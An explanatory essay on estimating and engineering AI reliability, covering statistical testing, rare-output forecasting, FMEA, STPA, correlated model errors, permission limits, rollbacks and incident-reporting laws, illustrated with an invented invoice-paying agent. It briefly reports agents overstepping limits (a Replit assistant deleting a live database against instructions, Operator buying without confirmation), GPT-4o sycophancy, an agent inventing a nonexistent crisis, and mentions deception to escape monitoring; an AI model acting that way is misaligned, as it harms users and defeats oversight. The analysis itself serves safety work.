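The curve can still describe repairs to the ordinary software around a model, and it may also fit a long series of versions. Min and colleagues fitted growth models to Waymo, Cruise, PonyAI and Zoox records of disengagements, in which self-driving software hands control back to a person. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests extending this approach to other AI systems. But a good fit shows that past changes helped on average, and the next version may be an exception.

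Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose treating retraining as a repair, and leave growth models that account for the model version to future research. They also warn that evidence of reliability expires when the model, its tools or the documents it searches change. Until somebody shows that failures carry over predictably from one model to the next, the safer practice is to measure reliability from scratch for each new model.

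### The rule of three

If testers leave a model unchanged and see no failures at all, they can calculate how high its failure rate might still be. Let p be the chance of failure in each trial. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. For 95 per cent confidence, testers reject any p that would have made such a clean result less than 5 per cent likely. At the boundary,

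e^(−np) = 0.05

np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It explains why 3,000 random tests without a failure support a failure rate below one in a thousand. A single failure among the n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

Civil aviation has a much stricter target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that even at exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to show that a system meets this target. Running 1,000 copies side by side would reduce this to about 340 years.

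Butler and Finelli at NASA considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of ten billion hours before its first failure. Even if 10,000 copies were tested at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

They then checked whether growth models could shorten the testing. In an earlier experiment, a program's chance of failure on each input had fallen from 0.98 to under 0.0008 over six successive versions. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure. Writing several separate versions of the program doesn't avoid the problem, because testers would have to show that the versions rarely fail together.

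The expected test time is shorter for a program that is used rarely and can be tested quickly. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's figures imply an expected test time of 1.3 years for the same target. Some AI systems might meet these conditions, but someone still has to decide whether each answer is right.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). By then, cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so more of the doubt was about the simulation and the program that judged the results. If the judge misses half of all failures, a test with no detected failures limits only the rate of the half it can detect, so the upper bound on the total failure rate doubles to 6/n. This matters for language models because developers often use another language model as the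 judge.

### What prior evidence can add

Testers rarely start with no information. They may know that the same team has built reliable systems before, or that the design is simple. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics to work out how much this could help. In a simple version of their formula, prior evidence counts as b hours of running without a failure. After t₀ hours of testing without one, the chance of running for another t hours is

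(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

With no prior evidence, b is zero, and a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50 per cent chance of running for another 1,000. If the testers start with confidence equivalent to a million hours, a failure-free 1,000-hour test raises the time the system has a 50 per cent chance of surviving from 1,000,000 hours to 1,001,000, so they had nearly all their final confidence before the test.

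It is hard to justify that much confidence in advance. If a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and the testers had no prior opinion of it, its chance of succeeding next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is 92 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the next project is like the last ten, and software engineers have no accepted way to measure that similarity. Bell's telephone switches in the United States, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

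*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies how to reason cautiously from an expert's opinion. If an expert is 99 per cent sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses, but can't say anything about the remaining 1 per cent, the worst case is that the system fails every time if the expert is wrong. The worst-case chance of failure on the next use is then about one in a hundred, and almost all of it comes from the expert's 1 per cent doubt.

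In a 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini suggest looking separately for evidence that a program contains no faults, because such a program would never fail. This could work for a nuclear protection system that consists of a few lines of code, but not for a language model that already makes mistakes. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

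### Forecasting rare outputs from a small test

The rule of three uses only the number of tests and whether any failed. With a language model, testers can also use the probability it assigns to every possible answer, including the bad answers it did not give. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast behaviour that had not yet appeared in a test.

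They call the chance that a query produces a particular bad behaviour its elicitation probability. A small test contains few of the most dangerous queries, so they estimated how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of queries increases. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n exceeds. For large n, they assumed that

log(−log Q(n)) = c − k × log n

They fitted the constants c and k to the ten highest probabilities in the test, then extended the line to larger numbers of queries. The following made-up example shows what the formula does:

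| Number of queries, n | Q(n) | Q(n) as a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | 10^(−2.67) |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | 10^(−1.78) |

Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the exponent shrinks by a third. The developer can measure the first two rows in a test of 1,000 queries and calculate the other two.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking for instructions to make it. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were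 very large, but most probabilities were so small that the absolute errors stayed below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones.

In most of these tests the researchers measured the probability of one sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. When they sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead, their predictions of whether any query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75 per cent of cases. The method also worked for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

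A behaviour that is very unlikely on any single query can still be likely to occur at least once across many queries. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing it, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent.

The method lets developers predict some failures without explaining them, but only under demanding assumptions. The test queries must come from the same source as the later ones, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, while popular services handle billions. A fit to ten points also depends heavily on which queries the test included. Most importantly, developers have to know which behaviour to measure. Nobody would have measured the general hostility that came from training on insecure code before Betley and colleagues discovered it, and the model's output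 probabilities would not have revealed the routing error in Anthropic's servers.

### Whether agents have become more reliable

Developers usually report how often an agent succeeds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves out much of what an operator needs to know. The paper proposes twelve measures in four groups and uses them to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

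| Group | What the measures cover | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether success survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded requests | Most models already near the maximum on the first two; modest gains on rewording |
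| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures | Better match; mixed results on separation |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Fewer violations |

The agents did 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The researchers also reworded every request five ways and gave tools a 20 per cent chance of failing. They had dropped 24 other airline tasks because of errors such as wrong answer keys, which make a correct agent look overconfident.

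Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has lagged behind capability. Over 24 months, their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but disastrous violation.

But some of the lag comes from how they measure consistency. An agent that succeeds in a share p of its runs of a task has an outcome consistency of (2p − 1)².

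| Success rate on every task | Outcome consistency | Chance of five successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.03% |
| 50% | 0 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 33% |

An agent whose success rate rises from 20 to 50 per cent becomes less consistent by this measure, though it is much more likely to succeed five times in a row. The researchers wanted to separate reliability from accuracy, and an operator may well prefer predictable failures to random ones. But the flat trend they found doesn't rule out that newer agents are more dependable for someone who needs the job done. The robustness scores also had little room to rise.

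On GAIA, the agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures had not noticeably improved, and it was worse in some of the newest models. Without this ability, an agent's confidence can match its overall success rate and still not help the operator decide which answers to check. For example, an agent that succeeds on 70 per cent of tasks might state 70 per cent confidence on every one. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, so other kinds of work may give different results.

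### When use changes

All these estimates assume that later use will resemble the test. Engineers define software reliability as the chance that a program will run without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that the same software can be much more reliable for some users than for others.

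A change in use can raise the failure rate even if the model stays the same. If 99 per cent of requests are ordinary and fail one time in 10,000, while 1 per cent are unusual and fail one time in 100, the overall failure rate is about one in 5,000. If unusual requests grow to 20 per cent, the rate rises to about one in 480. The share of unusual requests is likely to grow when a model improves, because people start giving it harder work.

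Testers who know the failure rate for each kind of request can recalculate the total for a new mix. But even a large test may include too few unusual requests to estimate their failure rate precisely. In 3,000 failure-free tests drawn from the original mix, only about 30 requests would be unusual. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate for those requests is 3/30, or about 10 per cent, a hundred times the bound for the whole test. An attacker can send only unusual requests and repeat the ones that cause failures.

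Operators can compare incoming requests with the test set and run new tests when the mix changes. They cannot test in advance for a kind of request nobody has thought of, and neither the growth curve nor the formula of Jones and colleagues gives a failure rate for it.

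## Designing systems to survive failures nobody has explained

An operator can prepare for a failure without knowing what will cause it. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, railways and chemical plants. To see how far their methods carry over to AI, imagine a company that receives 10,000 invoices a month and lets an agent pay them. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the order and the delivery record, looks up the supplier's bank account and tells a payment program to send the money. (All the figures for this company are invented.)

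### Listing what could go wrong

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a system part by part and list in a table the ways each part could fail. For each failure, they assess how bad the result would be, how often the failure would happen and how hard it would be to notice. In a common version, they score each of these from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores.

| Failure | Result | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of noticing | Product |
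|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment program times out | Supplier gets the money late | 2 | 7 | 1 | 14 |
| Agent pays an invoice twice | Supplier owes a refund | 4 | 4 | 2 | 32 |
| Agent misreads the amount | Wrong sum goes out | 5 | 4 | 4 | 80 |
| Agent accepts forged bank details | Money goes to a thief | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| Account lookup fails and agent makes up a number | Money goes to a stranger | 8 | 2 | 9 | 144 |

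*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of eight weeks of incidents in one working agent system, describes a failure similar to the one in the last row. A logging bug saved an error page where the system expected news, and the language model turned it into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. No detector went off, and the user received the analysis as a routine digest.

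*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds two useful considerations: whether the harm can be reversed and how much freedom the agent had when it failed. However, its severity ratings are only judgements. The multiplied scores in the table are equally rough. A frequent nuisance that scored 2, 9 and 8 would also get 144, although a company should worry more about forged bank details.

FMEA suits a pump, which has few parts that each break in a few known ways. The language model in the invoice agent is a single part, and nobody has a list of the ways it can fail. The company could write "model gives a wrong answer", but that entry is too broad to be useful. FMEA also considers each failure separately, so it can miss two small failures that do harm only together.

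### Working back from the accident

To build a fault tree, engineers start with the accident and work back to its causes. They add the probabilities of rare events when any one of them would be enough to cause the accident, and multiply the probabilities of independent events when all of them have to happen together.

Suppose the company adds two checkers, each a language model that compares a proposed payment with the documents and misses 1 per cent of wrong payments. The agent misreads the amount on 0.3 per cent of invoices, accepts forged bank details on 0.1 per cent and makes up an account number on 0.1 per cent. Then

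chance that the agent proposes a wrong payment = 0.003 + 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.005

chance that both checkers miss it = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

chance that a wrong payment goes out = 0.005 × 0.0001 = 0.0000005

With 10,000 invoices a month, the company should expect one wrong payment about every 17 years.

The calculation assigns zero probability to any cause that nobody thought of. Suppose the agent can also issue refunds through another program, which neither checker watches, and wrongly does so on one invoice in 10,000. That alone would cause one wrong payment a month, 200 times as many as the tree predicts.

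In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) object to such calculations, arguing that software and people do not fail at random. This objection is too strong for the invoice agent. The agent's faults may not be random, but the invoices that expose them arrive more or less at random, so the company can measure how often the agent fails. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a fault tree contains only failures, while an accident can happen when no part has failed.

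### Looking for unsafe actions

Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software was supposed to switch off the descent engines on landing. Engineers knew that the sensors in its legs would give a false signal when the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. Although the sensors and the software both worked as designed, the software treated the false signal as a landing and switched the engines off 40 metres above the ground.

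Analysts use their method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to look for unsafe actions instead of broken parts. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out its four steps. The analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, diagram who or what controls what, identify the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each could come about. An action can be unsafe in four ways, and the analysts turn each unsafe action into a rule by reversing it.

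| How a payment can be unsafe | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not make it | Agent leaves a valid invoice unpaid | Pay every valid invoice by its due date |
| The agent makes it | Agent pays for goods that never arrived | Pay only against a delivery record |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Agent pays a new account before anyone has confirmed it | Confirm new accounts by telephone first |
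| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Monthly payments continue after a contract ends | Stop payments on the contract's end date |

Leveson and Thomas insist that analysts describe the actual situation that makes an action unsafe, not what the controller believes. This is a great advantage with a language model, because the company doesn't need to know why the agent made a mistake. The rule about new accounts would stop the payment whether the agent misread an email, believed a forger or invented the number. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the related point that an AI system can operate exactly as its training shaped it and still contribute to a loss.

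The fourth step is harder because analysts must look for causes again. They can check whether the agent received wrong information, but if it misinterpreted the right information, they may be unable to say why. Analysts using STPA also consider only the worst case, so the company can't use the method to judge whether a telephone call is worth its cost. STPA covers only losses and actions that somebody has identified, so the refund program would get no rules if nobody had put it in the diagram.

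According to Leveson and Thomas, STPA has found every accident scenario that older methods found, and many more, in all comparisons so far. Because they developed and teach the method, others should repeat the comparisons. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that analysts have only recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced models, so AI companies have little experience with it.

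### Checkers that make the same mistakes

The fault tree's 17 years depends on the two checkers failing independently. They may instead share a weakness, such as confusing a 1 with a 7 in poor scans. Engineers call a single fault that disables several supposedly independent parts a common-cause failure. In a simple model of it, a share β of each checker's misses comes from a cause that affects both. If each misses a fraction q of wrong payments, the fraction they both miss is

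βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q at 1 per cent, the results are:

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Wrong payments that both miss | Average time between wrong payments going out |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 17 years |
| 1% | 0.02% | 8 years |
| 10% | 0.11% | 1.5 years |
| 50% | 0.50% | 4 months |

A third checker with the same weakness would hardly help, because the first term, βq, would stay as it is.

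*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, the programs ran on a million random cases. Individually they were very reliable, failing in about 0.07 per cent of cases on average, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, when about 127 would be expected if failures were independent.

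The published counts also show how much voting would have helped. If a system used three of the programs, chosen at random, and took the majority's answer, two or more would fail together about 37 times in a million cases, compared with 702 failures for an average single program. That is a 19-fold improvement. With independent failures it would have been more than 600-fold. (The real improvement might be somewhat larger, since two programs can fail on the same case with different wrong answers.)

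In Knight and Leveson's experiment, about half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and neither copying between students nor a bad specification caused them. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student allowed for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They caution that they tested only one small problem and that their result doesn't make it useless to write multiple versions of a program.

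Interest in N-version programming has grown again now that language models can write programs cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). But the models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of answers, from 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

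Models from the same company were more likely to make the same mistakes. So were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so the errors of the two best models on the market may not be very independent. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this, since two good models that both gave the true answer would be counted as making the same mistake. But nearly every pair of models agreed in their mistakes more often than chance would predict, and errors in the key are unlikely to explain all of that agreement.

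Shared mistakes also distort tests that use one model to judge another. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

The company could test whether its checkers are independent, but it would take a long time. By the rule of three, it would need 30,000 wrong payments with no joint miss to show that the checkers together miss fewer than one in 10,000. At 50 wrong payments a month, that would take 50 years. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about testing critical software in general. The company could go faster by making up wrong invoices, but they might not resemble real ones.

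A better approach is to choose a second checker that works differently. Ordinary code can compare the account number with the one the company paid last time, and it won't share a language model's tendencies. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) illustrates why this might help. In 99 of 1,600 diagnoses of sensor data, a language model rated a problem as low or medium in severity although a simple numerical alarm was high. The paper classes 20 cases as critical for safety and proposes passing a case on automatically whenever the alarm and the model disagree in this way.

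What happens when checkers disagree also matters. Knight and Leveson mention that the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its wing flaps and slats, and that the system disconnected itself if their results differed too much. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if two programs disagreed. Neither design depended on working out which program was right. The invoice company can hold a payment for a person to review when its checkers disagree, so that a wrong payment goes out only if both checkers accept it.

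### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Adding agents can reduce the amount of checking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams of nine to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had one manager and eight programmers. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of cases and a cost goal that was impossible to meet at the same time.

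Teams of agents using Anthropic's Mythos Preview caught a smaller share of cases than a single agent using the same model, by 59 percentage points. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on other work.

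On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it once they had discovered this. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the tendency of bystanders to leave an emergency to one another. When they adjusted for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4. The drop fits their explanation but does not prove it. A Claude model labelled the behaviours knowing how each run had turned out, though it had to support its labels with quotations. The behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

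Peer review did not reliably make teams of agents as safe as a single agent, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to write down what the whole system must do and appoint one agent as safety lead, who was responsible for the result and could change any agent's work. This brought teams close to a single agent's level of safety on almost every model. All the models were versions of Claude, so other companies' models may respond differently.

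The invoice company should make one agent responsible for ensuring that each supplier is paid the correct amount, and give it the power to stop a payment. But this agent may share the weaknesses of the agents it supervises, so the company still needs limits that apply even when every agent is wrong.

### Limiting the damage

The simplest limit is on what the agent may do. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. An instruction only influences the model, whereas other software enforces a permission. If the payment program blocks spending above $50,000 a day, the agent can't lose more than that, whatever goes wrong with it. The agent must also be unable to change the limit, as Lenat found when he had to put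 a core of Eurisko's code out of the program's reach.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose deriving such limits from STPA. Their example is an agent that moves clashing appointments and emails the people affected. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent explains the clash to colleagues by naming the appointment. To prevent this, separate software would check every tool call against four lists of rules. For the invoice agent, these could be:

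- block payments to accounts outside the approved list
- require a receipt after every payment
- allow small payments to regular suppliers without asking
- ask a person to confirm any change of bank details

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of the calendar agent, using a program that tries every sequence of steps up to a certain length. Without the rules, the program quickly found sequences that leaked private information. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule events and send emails. The proof covers only the formal model. In real use, the rules depend on correct labels for what is private, and Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software to enforce them.

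Making actions reversible gives people time to catch failures that the limits don't prevent. An agent can order hundreds of payments before a person has read the first alert, so the company could hold each payment for a day before sending it. This helps if somebody checks the held payments during that time.

Staged release limits the damage from a bad update. Suppose the old version of the agent makes a mistake on one invoice in 1,000 and the new one makes a mistake on one in 100. The company gives the new version 500 invoices and automatically returns to the old one at the third mistake. This rule would catch the bad update 88 per cent of the time, and it would reject an update as good as the old version only 1.4 per cent of the time. But those figures hold only if staff notice every mistake. In the ChatGPT conversations Potts and Sudhof studied, users visibly reacted to about one failure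 in eight. If staff noticed mistakes at that rate, the rule would catch the bad update only 3 per cent of the time.

In real AI products, going back to an earlier version has a better record than trying changes on a small group of users first. Anthropic runs such trials, but in 2025 they did not reveal any of three overlapping bugs. OpenAI ended the sycophancy of GPT-4o in about a day by restoring the previous model, before its staff fully understood the problem. Engineers rescue training runs in the same way, by returning to an earlier checkpoint. These are individual cases rather than controlled comparisons, and companies are more likely to publicise a rollback that worked. A rollback also restores only the software, so it can't recover money that an agent has already sent.

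While the agent is unavailable, the company needs a simpler way to pay its suppliers. An ordinary program could pay the invoices that match an order exactly and leave the rest to staff. If the program handles 70 per cent of all invoices and each of the others takes a person five minutes, staff will spend 250 hours a month on them. The company can't rely on this fallback if it has dismissed everyone who used to do the work.

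The company can use a service-level target to decide when to take these measures. If it aims to pay 99.9 per cent of invoices correctly and on time, it can accept ten failures a month. After the tenth, it stops updating the agent and sends more invoices to people until the rate recovers. The company can count failures without being able to explain them, but a late payment and a stolen $50,000 each count as one failure, so it needs a separate limit for large losses.

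### Agents that can do almost anything

All of this is easier for an agent with a few tools and one job. A general-purpose agent may write and run programs, browse the web and send email, so nobody can list all its unsafe actions. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent with such a wide scope, and recommend that companies build narrow agents for particular tasks. They would keep agents out of some high-stakes work entirely.

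Their reply gives up some of what makes general agents attractive. A company can keep more of that appeal by using a general model and changing its permissions for each job, so that the same model may send money while it pays invoices but not while it researches suppliers on the web. This works because there are only a few ways for an agent to make a harmful payment, whatever the reason for it. It stops working if the agent can run any program with full network access, since permission to run programs then includes nearly every other permission. The company would have to set limits on the whole computer instead, and these would be cruder.

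### Investigating and reporting incidents

Air accident investigators work separately from the courts and try to prevent the next accident rather than assign blame. They can help prevent it without fully explaining the last one. After TWA Flight 800 exploded near New York in 1996, the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had ignited, but it could not determine with certainty what had ignited it. The Federal Aviation Administration later required airlines to make the vapour in such tanks less flammable, which reduces the risk of an explosion whatever the source of the spark.

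Investigators depend on recorders to establish why a system failed. The Mars Polar Lander sent no data during its descent, so an early engine shutdown is only the most probable explanation of its loss. An invoice agent's recorder should save the model version, the instructions, every document the agent read and every tool call with its result, in a place where the agent can't alter them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an early bad decision may show its effects only many steps later, so the recorder has to cover the whole run. Even a perfect record doesn't guarantee that replaying the run will reproduce the failure.

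Thomas (2015) warns investigators against "root cause seduction", the temptation to stop at one cause, usually a person's mistake or a broken part. Investigators who stop there fix only a symptom, and the same accident happens again. If the invoice agent pays a forger, learning that anyone could change a supplier's bank details by email helps the company more than concluding that the model was fooled, even if it was.

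Few AI companies publish such investigations, though the postmortems from OpenAI and Anthropic come close. Lawmakers have begun to require reports of the most serious incidents.

| Law | Deadline for reporting | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 1 January 2027 |
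| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days at most, and sooner for deaths | December 2027 or August 2028 |

California's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It limits "critical safety incidents" to four kinds (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Three involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

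The public will not see the reports, which are exempt from records requests, and the versions sent to lawmakers may omit what companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The state must instead publish anonymised summaries, and the first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A developer must report an incident whenever it reasonably believes one has occurred, even if it is not certain, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the amendments bring the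 act closer to California's law. In the EU, an amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including AI used in hiring and medical devices.

An invoice agent that paid a thief would almost certainly fall outside all of these laws, and so would most of the failures that AI companies have investigated so far. The laws also don't require developers to find the cause of a failure. On California's form, a developer gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer can complete the form for a failure that nobody understands, and may file an amended report after learning more.
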